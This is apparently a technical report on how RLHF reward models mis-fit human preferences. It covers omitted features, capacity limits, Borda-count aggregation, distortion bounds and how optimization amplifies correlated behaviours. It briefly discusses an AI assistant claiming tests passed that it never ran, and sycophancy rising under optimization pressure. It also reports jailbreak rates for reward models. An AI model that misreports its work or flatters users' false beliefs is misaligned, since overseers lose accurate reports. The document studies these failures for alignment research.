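A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed only for learning the reward from preferences. Even with all the relevant information available and 52,326 comparisons, the success rate in another of the paper's feeding experiments was only 60 percent.

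### How the unexplained part shrinks the kept weights

In the length example, length predicts only a quarter of the variance in accuracy. The rest still affects the raters' choices, and no kept feature can account for it. In a logistic model, this unexplained variation pulls the kept weights toward zero, even if the omitted feature is uncorrelated with everything the model receives. In an ordinary linear regression, it would add noise to the estimates without changing what they converge to.

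For example, the kept features might give one response an advantage of 1 over another, while an omitted feature adds 2 to that gap half the time and subtracts 2 the other half. Raters would then choose the first response 95 percent of the time when the gap is 3 and 27 percent when it is −1. The average is 61 percent, which corresponds to a fitted gap of 0.45. This is less than half the original advantage because the logistic curve flattens out, so adding 2 to the gap raises the probability by 22 points, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 46.

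If the omitted term is instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, small kept weights shrink to about 0.61 of their true values.

Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials, where researchers estimate a treatment's effect on the odds of recovery. The paper *Making apples from oranges* explains that the odds ratio changes when a model includes another predictor of the outcome, even in an ideal randomized trial of any size. In its example, a treatment multiplies each patient's odds by 10, and a separate patient characteristic adds anything from −10 to 10 to the log-odds, with all values equally likely. Averaging over that characteristic reduces the odds ratio from 10 to about 1.6.

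A single formula covers both absorption and shrinkage. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derived it for normally distributed features by replacing the logistic curve with a rescaled Gaussian one. In the notation used here, it is

b ≈ (w + v·γ) / √(1 + 0.35·τ²),

where τ² is the variance of the omitted term that the kept features cannot predict. The numerator is the absorption formula again, and the denominator is the shrinkage. For τ = 2 the formula shrinks weights to 0.65 of their value, a little less than the 0.61 from direct calculation.

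Matthews and Badi checked the formula on simulated samples of two million. In one test the treatment had a true weight of 0.5, and the fitted model omitted one of two correlated covariates, each with a weight of 2. The estimated weight was 0.347 and the formula gave 0.350. When the model omitted both covariates, the estimate was 0.206 and the formula gave 0.220.

The denominator is the same for every kept feature, so as far as the formula holds, shrinkage multiplies the whole reward function by one constant. This doesn't affect best-of-N, and for a KL-regularized policy a developer can compensate by raising s. If the weights shrink to 0.61 of their value, s has to be 1.6 times as large.

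Shrinkage distorts trade-offs between features when the unexplained variance differs between parts of the data. Suppose tone has a true weight of 1 and formatting a true weight of 0.8. In half the pairs, a language model wrote the two responses independently. They have the same formatting but differ in tone and in an omitted accuracy term with a standard deviation of 2. In the other half, someone took a response and changed only its formatting. The fitted weight on tone shrinks to about 0.61, while the weight on formatting stays at 0.8. The reward model therefore gives formatting more weight than tone, even though the features are uncorrelated and the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

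The same thing can happen between prompts. If omitted features matter a lot for medical questions and little for small talk, the fitted gaps are too small for the medical questions, and a single value of s optimizes them less. It can also happen when developers add two reward models together. A helpfulness score that has shrunk to 0.61 of its proper scale gets too little weight relative to a safety score that has not shrunk, and developers can't detect the mismatch by looking at either score.

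### Which features go first when room is limited

So far the list of kept features has been taken as given. When a reward model has limited capacity, training selects which features to keep by how much each one reduces the log loss.

A reward model might have room for only one of two features that never differ in the same pair. The first is a matter of style, which has a true weight of 1 and differs in half the pairs. A model that ignores it predicts 50 percent for those pairs when the true probability is 73 percent. This raises the average loss by 0.111 nats on those pairs, or 0.055 nats over the whole dataset. The second feature is whether an answer recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. Raters always reject such an answer, but it appears in only 1 pair in 1,000.

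Ignoring the dangerous answers raises the average loss by at most 0.0007 nats per comparison. A model that predicts 50 percent on an affected pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whichever response wins, so ignoring the danger feature can add no more than that to the pair's loss. Only 1 in 1,000 comparisons is affected, which brings the average down to 0.0007. The style feature improves the fit by about 80 times as much, so the model keeps it and drops the danger feature.

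Making the danger more serious does little to keep it in the fitted reward. The table below shows how much worse the fit gets when it ignores a feature, for different true weights, and how common the feature would have to be to match the style feature.

| True weight | Raters choose the better response | Cost per pair that differs | Share of pairs needed to match style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.111 nats | 50% |
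| 2 | 88% | 0.328 nats | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.502 nats | 11% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.676 nats | 8.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.693 nats | 8.0% |

Beyond a weight of about 6, raters are nearly unanimous, so their choices carry almost no further information about how bad the worse response is. If the dangerous answer has a true weight of −1,000, it accounts for twice as much difference in true reward as style does, averaged over all pairs, but style still matters 80 times as much to the log loss. The fitted reward therefore drops rare, grave considerations first.

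These figures come from a deliberately extreme model, but the principle that training allocates capacity according to how much it reduces the loss is more general. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network with more features than neurons divides its capacity. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension, from 0 to 1, that the network devotes to it. At the minimum of the loss, all features with partial capacity have the same marginal value, meaning that a little more capacity for any of them would reduce the loss equally. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal value at zero capacity is below that shared value.

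They worked this out exactly for a toy network that has to reproduce a weighted sum of squared features. When the features are not heavy-tailed, the network gives a full dimension to each of the most important ones and leaves out the rest. When they are heavy-tailed, for example because they are usually absent and occasionally large, features of moderate importance share dimensions, because they rarely interfere. Rarity therefore makes a feature less valuable to the fit but also easier to store. The network still leaves out features that are unimportant enough.

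In real preference data, some features are much more common than others. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation down into a few active features at a time, to describe how the two responses in a pair differ. The study covered seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. An average of four active features per pair gave 67 percent of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing which response was preferred, so a few differences per pair account for most of what the reward model can predict on subjective questions.

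In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting differed in 45 percent of pairs and raised a response's win rate by 19 points. Refusing the request differed in 16 percent and lowered the win rate by 31 points. Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay differed in 9 percent and lowered it by 14 points. By the same conversion as above, ignoring formatting raises log loss by roughly 0.008 nats per comparison, ignoring refusals by 0.008 and ignoring roleplay by 0.0009. Formatting affects each choice much less than refusals do, but including it improves the fit about as much because it differs in more pairs.

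A feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair has no effect on the loss. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If the two responses in every pair reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, raters cannot reveal which they favor. The reward model's weight on that feature then comes from its initial value or from similar features.

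### Why adding features does not remove all the error

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that using a richer representation to address omitted features removes one part of the error and exposes another. They consider a reward model that converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes a score from the embedding alone, so responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

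Let ω again be the preference probability, pooled over all raters, and let p be the reward model's prediction. Now group together all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart, and let ω̃ be the average of ω within a pair's group. The excess loss, meaning the log loss beyond what the raters' own inconsistency makes unavoidable, splits exactly into two averages:

excess loss = average KL(ω ‖ ω̃) + average KL(ω̃ ‖ p).

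Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss, which is the preference information lost when the embedding merges different responses. They call the second the agreement cost, which measures how far the preferences that remain visible are from anything a single score can express. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for every pair in a group. The ratio ω̃/p is then constant within the group, so replacing ω by its group average doesn't change the total.

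Their example has three responses with two binary features, y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Two thirds of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. An embedding that contains only the first feature merges y₁ and y₃, so the reward model predicts an even split between them, when only a third of raters choose y₁. An embedding with both features separates all three responses, but the log-odds around the cycle then add up to 3 ln 2 (about 2.08), while any reward function requires them to add up to zero.

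In this example, if both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the three responses, the best available reward function predicts 50 percent for every pair, whichever embedding it uses.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The second feature moves the whole error from one column to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

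Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss, for reward functions whose predictions are no more extreme than the group averages:

excess loss ≥ 2·E + (L²/2)·C.

Here E is the average squared difference between ω and ω̃. C is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which at least a proportion 1/2 + δ of raters prefer each response to the next. The weight is the smallest value of ω̃(1 − ω̃) among the three pairs, so cycles containing a lopsided pair count for less. L is the log-odds for the proportion 1/2 + δ, which is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). In the three-response example, with δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.037 for the coarse embedding and 0.012 for the fine one. Both are below the true value of 0.038, as lower bounds should be, but the bound is much looser for the fine embedding.

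If each richer embedding preserves every distinction the previous one made, E never rises as the embedding gets richer. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on C rises at the same time, because averaging over merged responses hides cycles that reappear when the responses are separated. They conclude that the smallest and largest embeddings can both be suboptimal, and that the best size depends on the dataset. They also extend the decomposition to DPO.

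To test this, they began with several types of synthetic rater. Each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, but their pooled preferences contain cycles. They then used three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (people's judgments of conversations with chatbots). They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, and used pretrained language models to turn the jokes, sushi names and chatbot responses into embeddings of varying size. In each case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding got larger, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

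The first two findings support the decomposition, but it doesn't explain the intermediate minimum. If each embedding refines the previous one, as in the synthetic data, a reward model with the richer embedding can ignore the added detail and give the same scores as before, so the lowest attainable excess loss cannot rise. Overfitting cannot explain the minimum either, because the researchers measured the loss on the same preferences they fitted. That leaves the fitting procedure. For reward models, they ran gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit when there were many groups. For DPO, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so the scores were never adjusted to fit the richer embedding.

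The decomposition is still useful for diagnosis. A better representation can reduce the excess loss if most of it is embedding loss. If most of it is agreement cost, adding more features of the response will not help, and the developer needs something other than one score for everyone.

Dong and colleagues warn about repeated training, in which developers refit the reward model on responses from a policy that has shifted toward high scores. Each shift changes which pairs are common, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the embedding handles the newly common pairs well. They prove that the process can settle only where the reward is constant over the remaining responses and so no longer ranks them. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

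### Do large models have a capacity limit?

Reward models now have billions of parameters, so examples with room for only one feature may be less relevant to them. The evidence on whether capacity still limits these models is mixed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose largest model had 13 billion parameters, named limited capacity as one reason its reward model represented the raters' preferences imperfectly. Doubling the size of the model raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for doubling the data. On the subjective conversations that Movva and colleagues studied, however, fine-tuned reward models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters performed about equally well.

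The benefit of a larger reward model depends on the feature. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using users' votes as preferences. At every size, more training improved the models' ability to spot planted errors and off-topic answers. On questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, the larger models improved on more benchmarks, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. Performance on subjective preferences showed no trend with scale. A small reward model may therefore lack the capacity to learn correctness, which a larger one can learn.

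Developers do not always use their largest model as the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size. Reward models of 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable and they greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

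Short training also limits what a reward model learns. The same paper made a single pass over the comparisons because further passes quickly led to overfitting. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model goes through the same data twice. But *RewardBench 2* (2025), which confirms that one pass is common practice, cites several recent projects that got strong results with two or more.

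One of the preference datasets used in RewardBench 2 has 80,000 pairs. A feature that differs in 1 pair in 1,000 would differ in 80 of them, and a single pass would use each once. A network with enough capacity for the feature may still not learn it from so few examples, especially if the feature takes many different forms in text. The 15 million pairs in WorldPM would include 15,000 examples, so this limit weakens as datasets grow. Wang and colleagues also saw their largest model's loss drop suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which suggests that even a very long single pass can end while the model is still acquiring useful features.

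Some reward models use a fixed encoder, a pretrained network whose features don't change during training, so they cannot learn a distinction that the encoder has discarded. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objective answers partly because the text embeddings they used are unlikely to encode whether a response is correct. On the remaining questions, their results imply that fixed embeddings achieved about four fifths of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Fine-tuning the encoder removes the strict limit, but the model still has to learn the distinction.

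Learning a feature can be difficult even when the network has all the necessary information. Tien and colleagues trained a simulated robot to scratch an itch, which depends on the combination of contact, force and the previous point of contact. Neither larger reward models nor more data produced a policy that could do it. Performance improved greatly when the researchers supplied a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. Their standard reward model had only two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, so this is weak evidence about language models with billions of parameters.

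Increasing a reward model's capacity cannot make up for missing inputs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model which scores only the current observation must give the same score to different situations that look identical. For example, a coding assistant may report that all tests passed. A rater who checked the logs can tell whether the assistant ran the tests, but a reward model that receives only the report cannot. It will instead put weight on features of the report that correlate with having run the tests, such as a confident tone or a detailed list of results.

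The reward model also outputs a single number, so even a network of unlimited size that receives every feature still has the excess loss of 0.038 nats in the three-response example.

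## What the fitted reward makes of disagreement and hidden criteria

A reward model gives each response one score even when the people who supplied the comparisons disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for every kind of hidden context, fitting ranks the responses by Borda count if every response can have its own score. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response from the same pool.

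### Why fitting counts wins

Let ω(y, z) be the probability that raters choose y over z. When each response has its own score, the first-order condition makes its predicted win rate equal its real one:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of ω(y, z) = Borda count of y.

The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher fitted reward. A policy optimized hard enough returns the response with the highest count.

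Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common. They also add a small penalty on large scores so that the loss always has a minimum. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a version in which both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is, and the Borda count averages over that distribution. It traces the underlying identity back to Zermelo, well before RLHF. The result can fail if some responses are mostly compared with weak ones, because win rates then average over different sets of z for different responses.

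### A minority with a lot at stake

Suppose 80 percent of the college-admissions chatbot's customers are well-off and prefer an answer without the Pell Grant information by 1 unit. The other 20 percent have low incomes and prefer an answer with it by 10 units. Including the information is then better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units.

If customers always pick the answer they value more, the answer without the information wins 80 percent of comparisons, and including the information lowers the fitted reward by ln 4, or 1.39. At s = 3, a policy that starts out mentioning the grant in half its answers would end up mentioning it in 1.5 percent of them. If each customer follows the Bradley-Terry model instead, the answer without the information wins 58.5 percent of comparisons, and including it lowers the reward by 0.34. Raising the low-income students' stake from 10 units to 1,000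 barely changes these figures, because those students already choose the answer with the information nearly every time.

Least-squares regression on ratings would give the opposite result. If customers rated both answers on a common scale, the regression would predict the average rating of each and score the information 1.2 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, such a regression converges to average utility. The method requires ratings that mean the same thing from one person to the next.

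The paper also shows that when raters always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each rater's ranking of all the responses, averaged over raters. The count therefore ignores how much better one response is than another, so a response at the 99th percentile counts the same whether it is slightly better than the next one or determines whether a student can afford college.

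A better algorithm would not solve the problem, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same comparison data. Suppose everyone in a second population values the answer without the grant information 0.34 units more than the answer with it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this population also votes 58.5 percent against the information. Yet including the information raises average utility by 1.2 in the first population and lowers it by 0.34 in the second. For raters who choose deterministically, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that no algorithm that outputs a single utility function can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

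They also identify a case where the fitted reward correctly ranks responses by average utility. Under a mild condition, this happens when the differences between individual utilities and the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. Ordinary noise in judgment may come close to this pattern. The grant example doesn't, because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of content and divides people by income.

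### The case for Borda count

Borda count is a reasonable voting rule that some people would choose deliberately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes it as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use a small example to argue against it in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Counting pairwise wins across the five people gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though a majority ranks blue first.

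The fitted rewards are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model therefore predicts that 58 percent choose red over blue, but only 40 percent do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure to respect the majority. A defender of Borda count could reply that everyone ranks red first or second, while 40 percent rank blue last. An answer that nobody ranks last has some appeal for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer. Critics object that Borda count favors bland answers over distinctive ones for the same reason.

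Siththaranjan and colleagues also note, in Borda's favor, that maximizing average utility gives the most weight to the people with the strongest preferences. This helps the low-income students but could be dangerous when those people are extremists.

The dependence on the pool of responses is harder to defend. Blue beats red 3 to 2 when they are the only options, but adding green, which nobody ranks first, makes red win. If the responses in each pair are independent draws, red outranks blue whenever green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A language model that produces many paraphrases of one poor answer can therefore change which of two good answers the fitted reward ranks higher.

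Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the three people who favor blue claim to like green better than red, red's total falls from 7 to 4 and blue wins with 6.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Blue then beats red, but the low-income students still lose because they are outvoted on the only comparison that matters to them.

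### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a whole distribution of scores. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the response. One version learns a mean μ and a variance v for each response and predicts that raters choose y over z with probability

Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(v(y) + v(z))),

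where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed list of score levels.

The first test of the distributional method used artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response numbered *a* below 0.8 has utility *a*. From 0.8 upward, its utility is either 2*a* or 0, depending on a hidden coin flip, so the average is still *a*. Response 0.9 has a Borda count of only 0.5, the same as response 0.4's, because it loses to nearly everything when its utility is 0. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional method correctly estimated high variance above 0.8.

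The main experiment used HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scores the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
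|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one until the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes responses that do badly under one of the two criteria. The experiment measured how reward models score fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't show how a policy optimized against the 1st percentile would behave.

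The method can also detect that a dataset has hidden context. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the mixture. In the categorical version, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. Since 53% came from the mixture in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other, a developer needs a baseline to interpret it.

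### A response that everyone prefers can score lower

When the reward model can give each response any score, Borda count ensures that if every rater ranks one response above another, the fitted reward does too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this condition, called Pareto optimality or unanimity, can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of features, even if each rater's own preferences have exactly that form.

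Their example has six responses with two features each: A, B and C, and a close variant of each one. Two thirds of raters put weights of 1 and 3 on the features, and one third put weights of −1 and 0. Raters always choose the response they value more, and all 15 pairs are equally common. (The published proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which do not produce the ranking it needs. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that the theorem survives the correction.)

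| Response | Features | Value to majority | Value to minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Everyone values C′ above C, but the fitted reward puts C′ last. C′ can outscore C only if the second weight is more than twice the first, and the fitted weights are 0.42 and 0.09. The model predicts that 49 percent of raters choose C′ over C, but all of them do. This large error hardly affects the fit, because the first-order condition multiplies it by the feature differences, which are only 0.1 and 0.05. The other pairs, many of which differ by 1 or 2, determine the weights.

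The example works only because the raters disagree. If every rater belonged to the majority, training could fit all their votes by making the weights ever larger in the right direction. The minority votes the other way on 14 of the 15 pairs, which penalizes large weights and keeps them small.

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure occurs with a broad class of convex losses, not just the logistic loss. The fitted reward can differ from the majority's ranking even when some linear reward would reproduce that ranking exactly. In the example, a linear reward with weights of 0.25 and 1 ranks all six responses as the majority does, including C′ above C.

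Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. Their construction for polynomials of degree *d* uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, so it needs more responses as the function becomes more flexible. Because many raters are unlikely to agree perfectly on a pair, they consider unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If unanimity fails there, a response could score higher than another despite being less helpful and more harmful.

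Hollender and Kraiczy repair the failure by changing the comparisons. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the feature differences within pairs all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Similarity between two responses, as with C and C′, then no longer reduces the influence of a unanimous comparison. Majority rankings can still fail, and real text would only approximate these conditions.

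Nasipuri and colleagues keep the same data but fit the reward differently. They add an adjustable number, called slack, to each response's linear score. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that makes the scores agree with every unanimous pair, and with as many majority preferences as cycles allow. But slack is specific to each response, so it can't be used to score new ones. A second program therefore also penalizes the linear score for each pair it ranks wrongly, and the developer deploys only the linear score. On a dataset that records individual annotators' labels, the resulting reward violated only 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

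### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm from disagreement by distortion. This is the best average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person prefers y to z with probability σ(κ·(u(y) − u(z))). The number κ says how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls it β, which here stands for the weight on the KL penalty.)

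When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (κ/2)·(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)). Without a KL penalty, RLHF returns the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most the square of this number.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
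| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The lower limit comes from a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. Suppose κ is 10 and 31.6 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no method can do better than guess which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.316, while each of the others has 0.068, so when there are many responses, the best one has nearly 5 times the expected utility of a guess.

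The grant example fits this framework with κ = 10. The answer that includes the information has an average utility of 0.20, and the answer that omits it has 0.08, so optimizing the fitted reward lowers average utility by a factor of 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. The method trains a policy directly on preference probabilities to find one that no other permitted policy beats on average in comparisons. But with only the two answers to choose from, the resulting policy would also leave out the grant information, because the answer that includes it loses 58.5 percent of comparisons.

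Their most alarming result is that distortion can grow exponentially with κ in RLHF with a limit on KL divergence. Suppose κ is again 10 and nearly everyone values response A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but 3 people in 10,000 value only B, at 1. Almost all the comparisons involve C, which appears about 22,000 times as often as A or B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but the minority gives B slightly more wins against C than A gets, so the fitted reward puts B above A by 0.15. In direct comparisons, 73 percent of people prefer A to B, but these comparisons are too rare to noticeably affect the fitted reward.

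Suppose the base policy produces A and B equally often and almost never produces C. At s = 30, the optimized policy produces B 99 percent of the time and has an average utility of 0.0013. A policy that moved equally far toward A would average 0.099.

For this to happen, C, which nearly everyone loves, must be astronomically improbable under the base policy. The same optimization multiplies the odds of C against B by about 10¹⁰⁴, so C would end up more likely than B unless those odds started below about 10⁻¹⁰⁴. Gölz and colleagues recognized that their construction relies on a large difference between the comparison data and the base policy, and they left open what happens when the two match.

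Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They find that, in a representative regime, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards grows in proportion to κ·B, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the log-ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the base policy. When the two distributions match, distortion is proportional to κ, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not inherent in RLHF.

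Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by collecting comparisons between responses sampled from the base policy. The risk is greater when they reuse comparisons between other models' responses. Even when the distributions match, comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. The grant example has no mismatch and still loses a factor of 2.5, which is well within a guarantee that grows with κ.

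A system that knows something about its users can give them different answers. A chatbot that knew its users' incomes could include the grant information only for low-income students and reach an average utility of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the best single answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for every group in a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. The algorithm needs only one comparison per user. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

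They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using held-out ratings to measure utility. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The algorithm needs to know each user's groups during both training and deployment. When group membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee is no better than for a single answer.

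## How optimization changes the kept and the omitted features

Optimizing a policy against a fitted reward changes every feature of its responses that is correlated with that reward, including features the reward model never received. For example, rewarding length makes a chatbot's answers more accurate on average if its longer answers tend to be more accurate, and less accurate if its longer answers tend to be less accurate.

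### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for these changes. Let g be any bounded feature of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user. At optimization pressure s, the optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(s·r)/Z. The new average of g is therefore the base policy's average of g·exp(s·r), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the base policy's average of exp(s·r), subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance:

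change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(s·r)) / Z,

where the covariance is over responses from the base policy. So a behavior becomes more common exactly when it covaries, under the base policy, with the exponential of the fitted reward.

For a behavior that a response either has or lacks, let p be its share of the base policy's responses. Let m₁ be the average of exp(s·r) among responses that have it and m₀ the average among those that don't. Then

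change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Optimization multiplies the odds of the behavior by m₁/m₀. In the chatbot example from the first section, extra length added 1 to the reward. At s = 1, the odds of a long answer therefore rise by a factor of e, and the share of long answers rises from 50 to 73 percent.

Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy sticks to the facts whatever the user believes, so optimization has little to amplify. This holds at moderate optimization pressure, but a rare behavior with a high enough score can still take over, because m₁/m₀ has no upper limit.

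When s is small, exp(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, and the change in g is approximately s·Cov(g, r). For a yes-or-no behavior, only the difference in average reward between responses with and without the behavior then matters. At higher pressure, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the direction of change. In a construction from the same paper, every sycophantic response scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for a small fraction with a very high score. Suppose that fraction is 1 percent, its score is 5, and half the base policy's responses are sycophantic. Sycophancy rises to 60 percent at s = 0.5, returns to 50 percent near s = 1.04, and falls to 3 percent at s = 2. This reversal is welcome, but if the two groups' scores were swapped, a developer testing at low pressure would see sycophancy fall, and at higher pressure it would rise because of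 a few high-scoring sycophantic responses.

Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If there are no ties, then

change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Suppose the top-scoring 10 percent of responses are all sycophantic and the rest are not. Best-of-4 then returns a sycophantic response 34 percent of the time and best-of-16 does so 81 percent of the time, however small the difference in score. If sycophantic responses score only 0.1 higher than the rest, a KL-regularized policy at s = 1 increases their share from 10 to 11 percent.

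The proof of the weak-pressure result also shows that, at any s, the average of g changes at the rate Cov(g, r), where the covariance is taken over responses from the current policy. If g is the fitted reward r, this covariance is the variance of r, so the average fitted reward never falls as pressure increases. If g is the true reward u, its average rises as long as u and r are positively correlated among the current policy's responses.

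### When a correlation carries over

The earlier reward model, whose only input was length, gave length a weight of +0.3, although the true weights were −0.2 on length and 1 on accuracy. The covariance theorem predicts what happens when a developer optimizes a policy against this reward model. The calculation is original to this report.

Suppose that under the base policy length and accuracy are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(0.3s·length) moves its mean and leaves its spread alone. Average length rises by 0.3s, and average accuracy changes by 0.3s·ρ. The true reward therefore changes by

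−0.2 · 0.3s + 1 · 0.3s·ρ = 0.3s · (ρ − 0.2).

If the correlation of 0.5 found in the comparisons also holds in the base policy, the true reward rises by 0.09s. If length and accuracy are uncorrelated there, it falls by 0.06s. (The more exact fitted weight of +0.26 would shrink both figures by the same proportion.)

| Correlation in the base policy | Change in accuracy at s = 10 | Change in true reward at s = 10 |
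|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 0.2 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.1 |

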